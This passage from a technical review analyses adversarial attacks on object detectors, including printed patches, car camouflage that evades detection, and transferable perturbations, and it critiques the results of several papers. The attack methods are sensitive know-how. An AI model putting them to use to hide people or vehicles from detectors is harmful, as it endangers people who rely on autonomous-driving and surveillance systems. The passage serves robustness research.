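| YOLOv5, nano | 91.9 | 34.6 | 27.5 |
| YOLOv5, small | 93.8 | 33.3 | 37.7 |
| YOLOv5, medium | 96.7 | 74.1 | 62.4 |
| YOLOv5, large | 86.5 | 75.3 | 67.7 |
| YOLOv5, extra large | 88.4 | 80.7 | 78.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.5 | 72.6 | 68.9 |
| DETR | 77.7 | 51.2 | 48.9 |

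Model size mattered as much as design. The patches transferred well to the two smallest YOLOv5 models but had little effect on the largest ones, which share the same design. A random patch alone lowered DETR's score by 22 points, so DETR's worse score than Faster R-CNN's does not by itself show that the adversarial patches affected it more.

The advantage of superpixels is less certain than it appears from the table. Bagley and colleagues also trained a version of the Thys patch without the penalty on unprintable colours, and YOLOv2 scored 44.6 against it, compared with 25.0 against the version with the penalty. Removing a restriction should not weaken a digital attack, so much of this gap may be due to chance in training. Most of the differences between the two patches in the table are much smaller than this gap.

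For the physical test, Bagley and colleagues showed the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, at distances of 2 to 9 metres and a range of angles. This made the comparison repeatable but left out printing errors. The superpixel patches usually lowered YOLOv2's scores more than the Thys patch did, and all the patches tended to weaken with distance, though erratically. They also tested other detectors this way, but did not publish the results because the patches transferred too poorly.

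In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) asked whether a patch transfers better if its surrogate detector is harder to fool. They computed a patch against YOLOv10, trained the detector on images containing it, computed a new patch against the hardened detector, and repeated the cycle. YOLOv10 has no objectness output, so the attack lowers its raw "person" scores instead.

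Bayer and colleagues then pasted the patches into COCO images and tested them on 21 ordinary detectors from the YOLOv9 to YOLOv12 families. When each round of training used only the latest patches, second-round patches were clearly more effective than first-round ones, but patches from later rounds gradually lost this advantage. When training also used all earlier patches, later patches tended to be more effective, though unevenly. Bayer and colleagues suggest that a detector hardened against only the latest patches may drift away from ordinary detectors in its internal features. All these tests were digital and targeted only YOLO detectors, so they don't show whether the patches transfer to two-stage detectors.

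### One pattern for several detectors

*T-SEA* (2023), by Huang, Chen and colleagues, tries to improve transfer using one surrogate, by varying the input, the model and the patch during training. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), by Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, uses two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Their method, AdvAD, multiplies an objectness loss by a class loss and adjusts the weight given to each detector during training.

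On COCO, SSD scored 56.9 mAP with a grey patch, 40.1 with T-SEA's patch, 37.5 with a patch made by the older method of Thys and colleagues, and 32.1 with AdvAD's. SSD is the fairest target here because none of the patches had been trained on it. AdvAD's patch also lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP the most, to 29.3, but it had been trained on that detector, whereas the T-SEA and Thys patches had been trained only on YOLOv5. Adding SSD as a third surrogate for AdvAD lowered SSD's mAP only slightly further, to 30.7. Zhu and colleagues report high success rates with printed patches but support this only with example pictures, so all their measurements of transfer are digital.

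Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, give physical measurements for a pattern that covers a whole car. They chose four surrogates whose gradients pointed in dissimilar directions: YOLOv3 and three detectors with newer convolutional or transformer backbones. Their detection loss is

$$L_{\text{det}} = \Big(\log \sum_i \exp(S_i)\Big)^2$$

summed over the boxes that overlap the car, whatever their label. This is a smooth compromise between the losses of Thys and Wu and their colleagues. For the four boxes in the earlier example, its relative weights are about 0.69, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.005. A second loss flattens the detectors' internal features inside the car's outline, much as TransRPN disturbed the features under the RPN.

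Gradients from different detectors can cancel when the attack adds them. Liu and colleagues therefore divide the car's texture into small blocks and, in each block, make the detectors' gradients orthogonal and equal in length before adding them. With blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, the attack succeeded against the surrogate detectors in 76.8% of simulated views, compared with 62.9% with the whole texture as one block.

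The table gives the share of views in which a detector's confidence in the car dropped below 50%, first in the CARLA simulator and then for a physical 1:18 scale model car.

| Detectors | Simulation | Model car |
|---|---|---|
| The four surrogates | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Convolutional detectors | 82.1% | 72.8% |
| Transformer detectors | 80.0% | 70.6% |

Without the feature loss, the success rate in simulation fell to 68.8% on the convolutional detectors and 64.9% on the transformers. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which have similar designs, were a much worse pair of surrogates than two dissimilar detectors, and adding a fifth surrogate to the chosen four helped little.

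The drop of about ten points from simulation to the model car is smaller than the one Eykholt and colleagues found when they took their stickers outdoors. But a model car avoids some of the difficulties of a full-sized one. Liu and colleagues also compare their pattern with an ordinary car and other attacks, not with random paint. Given the *PADetBench* results, a comparison with random paint is needed to tell how much of the success comes from the optimised pattern.

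## The argument that all these attacks use the same losses and the same shared layers

The attacks described so far range from faint noise to painted cars and cause different errors, but Zhang and Wang argued in 2019 that such attacks have more in common than these differences suggest. They treat a detector as a network with two tasks, classifying objects and locating them. They argue that every attack they reviewed uses some variant of the classification loss, the localisation loss or both. Attacking one task can break the whole detector, they add, because both tasks use the same backbone and NMS uses the outputs of both to decide which boxes to keep.

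The claims about shared losses, shared layers and shared post-processing each need their own evidence. For example, DAG uses the same loss on every detector, yet its noise for a ZFNet-based detector barely affects a VGG-based one.

### Eight attacks and two losses

Zhang and Wang sorted eight attacks by the losses they use and by whether they aim for a particular wrong answer.

| Attack | Classification loss | Localisation loss |
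|---|---|---|
| ShapeShifter | Targeted | – |
| Lu and colleagues (stop signs and faces) | Untargeted | – |
| Eykholt and colleagues (stop signs) | Untargeted | – |
| DAG | Targeted and untargeted | – |
| UEA | Targeted and untargeted | – |
| DPatch | Targeted | Targeted |
| R-AP | Untargeted | Targeted |
| Li and colleagues | Untargeted | Untargeted |

A targeted localisation loss pulls boxes towards chosen coordinates. DPatch pulls them towards the patch, and R-AP pulls every offset towards 100,000. The background patches only push boxes away from their true positions, so Zhang and Wang classify their loss as untargeted.

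Some of the table's rows are incomplete. ShapeShifter also produced a stop sign using an untargeted attack. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* also describes a targeted attack, a sticker meant to make YOLOv2 report a stop sign where there is none. The attack first raises a box's confidence above 0.2 and then raises the probability of "stop sign" in that box. In preliminary tests, YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of video frames. The box confidence is an objectness score, and the table has no column for objectness.

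The table gives UEA and DAG identical entries, but UEA's entry leaves out the feature loss that Wei and colleagues added to DAG's class loss. This loss pulls the features in two backbone layers towards a fixed random pattern, and is probably why UEA works on SSD while DAG barely does.

### Would any attack fit?

A detector's raw outputs are class scores $s$, box offsets $t$ and, in some designs, objectness, which can count as another score. Suppose an attacker invents any function $F(s,t)$ and follows its gradient. By the chain rule,

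$$\nabla_x F = \Big(\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}\Big)^{\mathsf T}\frac{\partial F}{\partial s} + \Big(\frac{\partial t}{\partial x}\Big)^{\mathsf T}\frac{\partial F}{\partial t}$$

The first term changes the scores and the second changes the boxes. Any gradient attack on the outputs therefore mixes the two, and one can always describe it as a combination of variants of the task losses. The claim is true almost by definition for these attacks, so it can't explain why one works better than another.

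The word "variant" also covers very different losses. In R-AP, the shape loss dominates the label loss, while the background patches use a shape loss whose gradient can vanish. Both are localisation losses, but these details largely determine what each attack does.

The classification is more useful to a defender. If a few losses cover most attacks, a defender can train a detector against those losses instead of each attack separately, as Zhang and Wang do in their own defence.

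### How a shared backbone can align two tasks

The claim about shared layers has more content. Let $h$ be the features that the backbone computes from the image $x$, and let $J = \partial h/\partial x$ be the backbone's Jacobian, the table of how fast each feature changes with each pixel value. Each head turns the same features into its own loss. If $u_c$ and $u_l$ are the gradients of the classification and localisation losses with respect to the features, the gradients with respect to the image are

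$$g_c = J^{\mathsf T} u_c, \qquad g_l = J^{\mathsf T} u_l$$

Both gradients pass through the same matrix. Their inner product, which determines whether they point the same way, is

$$g_c^{\mathsf T} g_l = u_c^{\mathsf T} J J^{\mathsf T} u_l$$

If the backbone responded equally in all directions, $JJ^{\mathsf T}$ would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and the image gradients would be exactly as aligned as the head gradients. Real backbones are more sensitive in some directions than in others, so $JJ^{\mathsf T}$ gives the more sensitive directions extra weight.

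Suppose a toy backbone has two pixel values and two features, and the first feature is ten times as sensitive as the second, so $J = \text{diag}(10, 1)$. The table shows the effect of $J$ on two pairs of head gradients. The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

| Head gradients | Cosine | Image gradients | Cosine |
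|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | (10, 1) and (10, −1) | 0.98 |
| (1, 3) and (−1, 3) | 0.80 | (10, 3) and (−10, 3) | −0.83 |

In the first row, the two heads have nothing in common, yet their image gradients are almost parallel. One FGSM step of size 1 on the classification loss raises both pixel values by 1. To first order, this raises the classification loss by 11 and the localisation loss by 9. An attack on the localisation loss would have raised it by 11, so the classification attack does most of the same damage without targeting the boxes. The same step would not have changed the localisation loss if the backbone were equally sensitive to both features.

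The second row shows the opposite effect. These heads mostly agree, except about the sensitive feature, and the backbone makes their image gradients point in nearly opposite directions. A classification attack would then lower the localisation loss, at least at first. The derivation therefore shows that a shared backbone can align the two tasks, but not that it does so in a real detector.

Even weak alignment can matter when an image has hundreds of thousands of pixel values. Suppose that every pixel value has an equal effect on the localisation loss, and that the two gradients agree in sign at 55% of them. A classification attack then raises the localisation loss through 55% of the values and lowers it through the other 45%, so the net increase is a tenth of what a direct attack would achieve. In the earlier FGSM example, where a budget of 8 raised a loss by 21.6, a tenth would be about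 2.2.

### Damage across tasks, before NMS

To see whether an attack on one task damages the other, Zhang and Wang attacked an ordinary SSD with one step of PGD and a budget of 8. They measured its outputs before NMS, which rules out NMS as the link between the tasks. For anchors whose IoU with a true object was above 0.5, they recorded how often the label was right and how well the predicted box fitted the object. Attacking either the classification loss or the localisation loss made both the labels and the boxes worse.

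This is the best evidence in the paper for the explanation based on shared layers. Zhang and Wang don't report a control with random noise of the same size, but such a control probably wouldn't have changed the conclusion, since stronger random noise did little damage in the TransRPN tests.

Zhang and Wang then plotted the two image gradients against each other, pixel by pixel. The gradients had different ranges, and the points did not lie along the diagonal. They conclude that the gradients share some directions but are not fully aligned, and may conflict. They give no cosine or correlation, so it is hard to tell how strong any conflict is.

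The difference in size is weak evidence of which task is more vulnerable, because the two losses have different units. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* found that a classification attack on SSD-based detectors changed the classification loss much more than a localisation attack changed the localisation loss, and concluded that classification is less robust. But lowering a probability from 0.9 to 0.006 adds 5 to the classification loss, whereas moving a well-placed box sideways by the full width of its anchor adds only 0.5 to the localisation loss, even though it ruins the box completely. The loss's scale also has no effect on an attack that uses a single loss and follows only the sign of its gradient. Scale matters only when the attacker adds losses together.

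In another test, Zhang and Wang started attacks from many random points within the budget around one image, using one loss or the other for each attack. They plotted the resulting adversarial examples with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional data in two dimensions so that similar items tend to be close together. The two sets of examples partly overlapped, but each also had a large region of its own. This is weak evidence because the plot covers only one image and t-SNE can distort distances.

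Large changes to the shared features can hurt both tasks even when the two attacks' gradients point in opposite directions. A gradient describes only small changes, and a trained detector's boxes are usually close to correct already, so a large change can overshoot. Suppose an offset is wrong by 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.005. A classification attack that moves the offset by 2 in the direction that initially reduces the error takes the error past zero to −1.9 and raises the loss to 1.4.

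### Does adding the losses help?

If the gradients conflict, attacking the sum of the losses should be less effective than expected. Some results from Li and colleagues' tests of background patches fit this. They attacked 13 detectors with a class loss, a shape loss and the two combined. On ten of the detectors, the combined attack did more damage than the weaker of the two separate attacks but less than the stronger. However, the combined attack may also have stopped early, so conflict is only one possible cause.

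In *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) added attacked images to the training data of EfficientDet, a family of one-stage detectors, to improve its accuracy on unattacked images. Images made by attacking the total loss worked about as well as, or worse than, those made by attacking the classification loss alone. Chen and colleagues attributed this to the conflict that Zhang and Wang described, but did not measure the gradients in their own detectors.

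### Four attacks on an undefended SSD

Zhang and Wang's undefended SSD scored 72.1 mAP on clean VOC images. With a perturbation budget of 8, attacking the classification loss lowered this to 1.5, attacking the localisation loss to 0.0, DAG to 0.3 and R-AP to 6.6. Even with a budget of 2, mAP fell to about 4.

These figures show that attacking either loss is enough to disable the detector, but they don't show that the two tasks share a weakness. mAP counts a detection as correct only if both its label and its box are right. Suppose a detector used two completely separate networks, one for labels and one for boxes. If a box 100 pixels wide fits its object exactly, shifting it sideways by 34 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.49, just below the threshold of 0.5. An attack that shifted every box this far would reduce mAP to zero without changing any labels. mAP would therefore link the two tasks even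 without a shared backbone or NMS. Only the test before NMS avoids this problem, because it scores labels and boxes separately.

Zhang and Wang also show one image under the classification attack at several budgets. At a budget of 2, the detector mislabelled the dining table, missed a horse and a person, and reported a chair that was not there. One loss produced mislabelling, vanishing and fabrication in the same image, so the loss an attacker uses does not determine the kind of error. This is probably due in large part to SSD's classification loss including the background class. Raising that loss can make the detector classify an object's boxes as background, or background boxes as objects.

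### R-AP on detectors without an RPN

Li and colleagues designed R-AP to attack the RPN and tested it only on models that have one, but it also worked on SSD and the other one-stage detectors that Zhang and Wang attacked, none of which has an RPN. On VOC, R-AP left six combinations of detector and backbone, including YOLOv3, between 6.6 and 8.8 mAP. On COCO, it lowered an SSD from 39.8 to 2.8.

R-AP's loss can be applied to SSD because it needs only a list of candidate boxes, each with a score and four predicted offsets. SSD has no RPN, but it produces such a list for its anchors. Zhang and Wang do not say how they adapted the label loss to SSD, which has a background class instead of an objectness score. They changed the update rule to use only the sign of the gradient in every attack, while the original R-AP keeps the gradient's proportions.

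The result supports the claim that the same loss works on different detectors, but it is not evidence that the detectors share a weakness. Zhang and Wang computed new noise for each undefended detector from that detector's own gradient, so noise computed on an RPN might still have failed on SSD. Li and colleagues used the same losses to make background patches for both one-stage and two-stage detectors, but patches made for one family barely worked on the other.

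R-AP was also the weakest of the four attacks on SSD, even though its gradient comes almost entirely from the boxes and an attack using the ordinary localisation loss reduced SSD to 0.0 mAP. This may be because R-AP ignores boxes that score below 0.4. SSD's benchmark keeps boxes that score as low as 0.01, so well-placed boxes with low scores could still contribute to mAP. This explanation assumes that Zhang and Wang kept R-AP's original threshold.

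### Objectness in YOLOv4

Zhang and Wang's scheme has two losses, but YOLO detectors since YOLOv3 commonly have a third. Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, attacked YOLOv4's three losses separately. Without an attack, the detector scored 80.10 mAP on KITTI and 66.10 mAP on a set of COCO images with traffic-related objects. The table shows how many points of mAP each attack removed with a perturbation budget of 8.

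| Loss attacked | KITTI, one step | KITTI, ten steps | COCO traffic, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | 10.44 | 10.66 | 3.24 |
| Classification | 9.65 | 9.59 | 3.58 |
| Objectness | 27.31 | 55.83 | 47.08 |
| All three | 22.04 | 55.48 | 46.88 |

The two losses in Zhang and Wang's scheme did little damage here, and ten attack steps did hardly more than one. Nearly all the damage came from the objectness loss. This counts against a strong version of the argument, in which a weakness in the shared backbone makes every task's loss equally effective for an attack. YOLOv4's three outputs share a backbone, but the choice of loss changed the damage on KITTI more than fivefold.

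Part of the reason is probably the number of boxes each loss covers. In YOLOv4, the classification and localisation losses apply only to boxes matched to an object, while the objectness loss applies to every box in the image. Choi and Tian's example images show many false detections under the objectness attack, which suggests that it raised the scores of background boxes. SSD's classification loss covers background boxes too, so a classification attack on SSD resembles Choi and Tian's classification and objectness attacks combined.

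The same difference may explain why DAG, which uses only class scores, left Zhang and Wang's YOLOv3 at 0.1 mAP. They report training all their models with SSD's type of loss. If YOLOv3 was among them, its classes would have included background, so DAG could have changed objectness as well.

The gap in the localisation results is harder to explain, because the localisation loss covers only matched boxes in both detectors. Attacking it reduced SSD's mAP to zero but lowered YOLOv4's by about 11 points on KITTI. The tests used different datasets, and YOLOv4's localisation loss is based on IoU instead of smooth L1, so the gap could have several causes.

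Choi and Tian made their own t-SNE plot for one KITTI image. The examples from the classification and localisation losses did not overlap, while the objectness examples partly overlapped both. They suggest that objectness attacks work so well because the other two tasks depend on objectness. The number of boxes is a simpler explanation, and the plot cannot show which is correct. In the one-step results, adding the other two losses to objectness reduced the damage by about five points, which does fit the idea of conflicting gradients. With ten steps, this difference almost disappeared.

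### What NMS adds

Zhang and Wang's second explanation is that NMS links the two tasks when the detector is in use. NMS ranks boxes by class score and deletes them by overlap, so a change in a box's score or position can alter both the final labels and the final boxes. In the earlier dog example, a lower score caused NMS to output a worse-placed box, and a small shift of one box produced a second "dog" label. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* also notes that the class scores determine which boxes the detector selects, so damage to classification can affect the boxes too.

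But the attacks can work without this link. In the test on SSD, damage across tasks appeared before NMS ran, and NumbOD disabled Deformable DETR, which does not use NMS. NMS probably adds to the damage on detectors that use it, but Zhang and Wang's results don't show how much, because they report label accuracy and IoU before NMS but mAP after it.

### Attacks that fit badly

Some later attacks, such as TransRPN, use neither task loss and target only the backbone's features. These attacks count against the claim that all attacks share a loss, but they support the shared-layer explanation, because corrupting the features was enough to damage the final detections.

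Attacks on NMS fit this argument only loosely. ShiftAttack resembles a classification attack because it raises the score of a badly placed box, but the resulting error is in the box's position. Phantom Sponges raises box scores, as an objectness attack might, but it aims to slow NMS, which no task loss measures. *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* does not use gradients.

A more direct test of the shared-backbone explanation would compare an ordinary SSD with one that has a separate backbone for each task. If attacking one loss damaged the other task only in the ordinary version, the shared layers would be responsible. Zhang and Wang did not make this comparison, and separate backbones might not protect the second task if they had the same design. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) used a separate model for each task. Noise computed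 on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone still lowered the mAP of a Mask R-CNN with the same type of backbone from 19.8 to 1.5. The mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a transformer backbone fell only from 31.8 to 17.0.

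## What transfer between detectors shows about a shared weakness

If detectors share a weakness, noise computed on one should also cause errors in others. Transfer is therefore an indirect test of the shared-layer explanation, and which detectors the noise transfers between should show where the weakness lies. If it lay in the RPN, noise would transfer between two-stage detectors but have little effect on SSD and YOLO. If it lay in the backbone, noise would transfer between detectors with the same backbone, even if their heads differed. If the cause were broader, such as similar training photographs, noise would transfer between almost any two detectors.

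Successful transfer is better evidence about a shared weakness than failed transfer. If noise made to attack one detector also degrades another, and random noise of the same size does not, both detectors must respond to some of the same patterns. Transfer can fail for other reasons, such as very faint noise or a change in image size. DAG and R-AP transferred poorly between backbones, while TransRPN, which attacks features, did much better. UEA, RAD and OSFD also target internal properties that detectors might share.

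### UEA: pulling features towards a random pattern

UEA trains a generator, a network that takes a clean image and outputs an attacked one. Its training loss has four parts:

$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{sim}} + L_{\text{DAG}} + \sum_{m} \epsilon_m \lVert A_m \odot (X_m - R_m) \rVert_2$$

The first part comes from a second network trained to tell attacked images from clean ones, and the second penalises distance from the clean image. Both make the noise hard to notice. The third is DAG's class loss. In the last part, $X_m$ is the feature map from one of two VGG-16 layers, $R_m$ is a random map that stays fixed during training, and $\epsilon_m$ is a small weight. The map $A_m$ is largest where many confident proposals overlap, so the attack concentrates on the objects.

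Wei and colleagues computed the losses on a Faster R-CNN and tested the noise on SSD, whose mAP fell from 68 to 20. When they removed the feature loss, the generator still fooled Faster R-CNN but had only a limited effect on SSD. This is good evidence that the feature loss produces the transfer. However, both detectors have VGG-16 backbones, so the test doesn't show whether the noise would transfer to a detector with a different backbone.

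Later figures suggest that the advantage disappears when the backbone changes. In a comparison that Yahn compiled from other papers, UEA noise left DETR at 28.5 mAP and a detector with a Swin backbone at 50.7. DAG noise left them at 28.6 and 50.7. (Swin is a transformer that serves as a backbone.)

UEA's noise is also large. Yahn lists its maximum change as 0.343 of the pixel range, or about 87 on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with 8 for TOG. UEA discourages large changes but sets no hard limit. Some of the damage to SSD may simply come from the amount of noise.

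### RAD: erasing the evidence for a box

Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance Attack on Detectors*, looked for a property that detectors share even when their backbones differ. They chose the relevance map, which shows how much each pixel contributed to a chosen output. To compute it, they start at the output and work backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs:

$$R_n = \sum_m \frac{a_n w^+_{nm}}{\sum_{n'} a_{n'} w^+_{n'm}}\, R_m$$

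Here $a_n$ is the activation of input $n$ and $w^+_{nm}$ is the positive part of its weight to neuron $m$. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.8 and its two inputs contribute 3 and 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. Layers whose values can be negative need a longer formula.

RAD computes one combined map for the class scores of 20 high-confidence boxes, then changes the image to suppress that map. The map is a function of the pixels, so the attacker can follow its gradient. RAD averages this gradient over progressively darker copies of the image, which makes the noise depend less on the exact input.

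Chen and colleagues computed the noise on YOLOv3, with a budget of 16, and tested it on eight other detectors, none of which uses YOLOv3's Darknet backbone. The table gives mAP on COCO for four of the eight.

| Noise | SSD, VGG-16 | RetinaNet, ResNet-101 | Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | EfficientDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 53.9 |
| Random noise and resizing | 24.9 | 31.2 | 31.6 | 48.6 |
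| From a classifier | 16.4 | 21.3 | 22.8 | 42.3 |
| DAG on YOLOv3 | 20.8 | 22.8 | 23.4 | 40.6 |
| RAD on YOLOv3 | 14.6 | 16.3 | 17.0 | 35.0 |

RAD did the most damage, but the paper's claim that mAP more than halved on all eight detectors is overstated, since EfficientDet's mAP fell by only 35%. The control with random noise and resizing accounts for about 9 of the 24 points that Faster R-CNN lost.

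DAG transferred much better here than in its original tests. Chen and colleagues had replaced its update rule because the original produced very small perturbations, so their small size probably explains part of DAG's earlier failure to transfer to other backbones.

The most surprising result is in the third row, where the noise comes from an earlier attack that trained a generator on paintings to fool Inception-v3, an image classifier. Inception-v3 does not predict boxes, and none of the four detectors uses it as a backbone, yet the noise did about as much damage as DAG noise from YOLOv3. Some of the weakness must therefore be common to image-recognition networks in general.

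Chen and colleagues attribute RAD's transfer to similar relevance maps across detectors, and their example pictures do show this similarity. But two networks can rely on the same part of an object without being fooled by the same noise. The paper's results with other surrogates also don't clearly support the backbone explanation. Noise from a Mask R-CNN with a ResNeXt-101 backbone lowered mAP by 26% to 35% on three detectors with that backbone, and by 28% to 33% on SSD, YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Cascade R-CNN, which have other backbones.

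Noise made on RetinaNet gave an even odder result. It cut YOLOv3's mAP by 82%, from 33.4 to 6.1, but cut Cascade R-CNN's by only 34%, although Cascade R-CNN has the same ResNet-101 backbone as RetinaNet. Chen and colleagues computed noise for YOLOv3 and RetinaNet at the same image size, which might have helped the noise transfer. But noise made on YOLOv3 showed no such advantage on RetinaNet, cutting its mAP by 57%, compared with 58% for Faster R-CNN and 55% for Cascade R-CNN.

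### OSFD: weakening the object and strengthening its edges

Ding, Chen and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, returned to the backbone. Their attack, OSFD, maximises

$$L = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j} \big(F_{ij}(T(x')) - k\,F_{ij}(x)\big)^2, \qquad k = 3$$

where $F_{ij}$ is feature $j$ in stage $i$ of the backbone, $N_i$ is the number of features in that stage, and $x'$ is the attacked image. At each step, $T$ randomly rotates the image by up to 7 degrees and resizes it slightly, and then blurs it.

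The table uses invented figures to show the effect of the rotation and the factor of 3 at the start of the attack.

| Position | Clean feature | Three times the clean feature | Feature after rotation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the dog | 10 | 30 | 9 | −21 |
| Just outside it | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Distant background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximising the squared differences pushes the negative and positive differences further from zero, so the feature on the dog falls and the feature just outside it rises. The detector misses the dog and tends to report smaller or misplaced boxes around it. Without the factor of 3, the first difference would be only −1, and little would focus the attack on the strongest features.

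Ding and colleagues tested this on 2,000 VOC images, using 200 steps and a budget of 5. For comparison, they ran TOG's untargeted attack, adding momentum and random resizing to help it transfer. The table shows the percentage of clean mAP that each target lost, calculated from their scores. VFNet, YOLOF, FCOS and YOLOX are all one-stage detectors.

| Attack and surrogate | VFNet, ResNet-50 | YOLOF, ResNet-50 | FCOS, ResNet-50 | DETR, ResNet-50 | YOLOv3, Darknet | YOLOX, CSPDarknet | Mask R-CNN, Swin |
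|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG on VFNet | – | 78 | 82 | 93 | 46 | 44 | 43 |
| TOG on Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 91 | 67 | 53 | 61 |
| TOG on YOLOv3 | 43 | 44 | 45 | 41 | – | 45 | 32 |
| TOG on Mask R-CNN | 84 | 81 | 83 | 83 | 75 | 76 | – |
| OSFD on Faster R-CNN, no rotation, resizing or blur | 93 | 95 | 95 | 91 | 42 | 30 | 39 |
| OSFD on Faster R-CNN, complete | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 91 | 80 | 88 |

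The first two rows support the backbone explanation. VFNet's noise cut DETR's mAP by 93%, and DETR has neither anchors nor NMS but has the same backbone. The noise cut YOLOv3's mAP by only 46%, though YOLOv3 is a one-stage detector like VFNet. TOG attacks the detector's outputs, so this pattern is not simply a result of attacking features. Ding and colleagues conclude that similar backbones share similar vulnerabilities.

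The DAG experiments left open whether noise transfers because two backbones began from the same weights. A ResNet-101 has more layers than a ResNet-50, so the two cannot have started from identical weights. In these results, noise from the ResNet-101 Faster R-CNN still reduced the mAP of every ResNet-50 detector by more than 90%. The shared design, or the images used to train the backbones, must account for much of the transfer.

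But the YOLOv3 row shows no sign of a backbone effect. YOLOX's CSPDarknet descends from YOLOv3's Darknet, yet YOLOX lost the same share of its mAP as FCOS. Noise from the Swin-based Mask R-CNN also worked well on every convolutional detector, which would not be expected if noise transferred only between detectors with similar backbones.

The last two rows suggest why some attacks appear to be confined to one backbone. Without the random changes to the image, OSFD removed over 90% of the mAP from the ResNet detectors but only 30% to 42% from the others. With the changes, it removed at least 80% from every detector. The changes seem to steer the attack towards patterns that work on many types of backbone rather than just one.

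### Attacking several detectors at once

An attacker can also look for common patterns directly by computing noise on several surrogates together. CAA and EBAD both do this, and try to make the detector give a chosen object a chosen wrong label. Such an attack is harder to transfer because the target has to make one particular error.

*Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021) introduced CAA, which attacks Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 together. It also changes or adds other objects to make the false label more plausible. To get a monitor labelled as a sofa, for example, it adds a potted plant, because sofas and potted plants often appear together. After each attempt, CAA checks the target's output and adds another supporting object if the attack has failed.

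On VOC with a budget of 10, CAA succeeded on DETR in 9.6% of cases without helpers, 17.4% with random helpers and 20.2% with plausible helpers, which are chosen to fit the scene. Random helpers therefore gave most of the improvement. Some of it may come from the extra attempts, since the attack stops as soon as one works.

EBAD deals with a problem in adding up the surrogates' losses. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, found that YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's, so an ordinary sum mostly attacks YOLOv3. EBAD gives each of the $N$ surrogates the weight

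$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_{j} L_j}{N\,L_i}$$

With losses of 60 and 1, the weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, so each surrogate contributes 30.5 to the total. At a budget of 10, this balancing raised the success rate on Faster R-CNN from 27.9% to 71.1%. The success rate also rose on detectors outside the ensemble, from 11.6% to 30.9% on RetinaNet and from 5.6% to 12.2% on DETR. A badly weighted sum can therefore make detectors seem to have less in common than they do.

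EBAD can then adjust the weights for a particular target using up to five queries. This raised the success rate to 53.2% on RetinaNet and 29.0% on DETR. The adjustment requires the target's loss, which a real service probably wouldn't return, so Winter and colleagues classify EBAD as a grey-box attack.

### The 2026 benchmark

These papers used different datasets, noise limits and definitions of success. In February 2026, Winter and colleagues ran OSFD, CAA, EBAD and Phantom Sponges on the same seven detectors, all trained on COCO and tested on VOC 2007.

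Winter and colleagues report mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and add two measures. AP_loc merges all the classes into one before computing average precision, so a wrong label doesn't lower the score if the box is well placed. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of true objects whose most confident well-placed box has the right label. A missed object also lowers CSR because the object still counts in the total, although Winter and colleagues describe the measure as independent of localisation failures.

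The two measures separate the attacks to some extent. When EBAD targeted YOLOv3, the detector's CSR fell by 51% and its AP_loc by 19.5%. The same noise lowered DETR's CSR by 34.3% and its AP_loc by 20.1%. It damaged labels more than boxes on both detectors, so the type of error seems to transfer with the noise.

Winter and colleagues use LPIPS to measure how visible the noise is. LPIPS compares the features that an image classifier computes for the clean and attacked images. OSFD noise from YOLOv3 changed pixels by at most 7 but had an LPIPS of 0.19, while EBAD noise with a maximum change of 10 had an LPIPS of 0.11. A small pixel limit therefore does not guarantee less visible noise. The strongest version of CAA had an LPIPS of 0.31 and still transferred much less well than OSFD, so more visible noise does not explain OSFD's advantage.

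The table shows the percentage of clean mAP that each detector lost. CAA used its stronger setting (strength 30), with YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates.

| Target | Backbone | Stages | OSFD on YOLOv3 | OSFD on Faster R-CNN | OSFD on Mask R-CNN | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | One | 91.3 | 70.4 | 67.3 | 92.1 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | One | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 41.2 |
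| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | Two | 90.7 | 95.7 | 89.8 | 95.7 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | One | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 54.7 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | Two | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 | 15.8 |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | One | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 10.6 |
| DINO | Swin-L | One | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 3.8 |

The paper's separate table of AP_loc and CSR has identical rows for FCOS and Mask R-CNN, even for clean images. The two detectors have different mAP scores, so the duplicate row is probably a copying error, and mAP is the safer basis for comparing them.

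### Backbone or number of stages?

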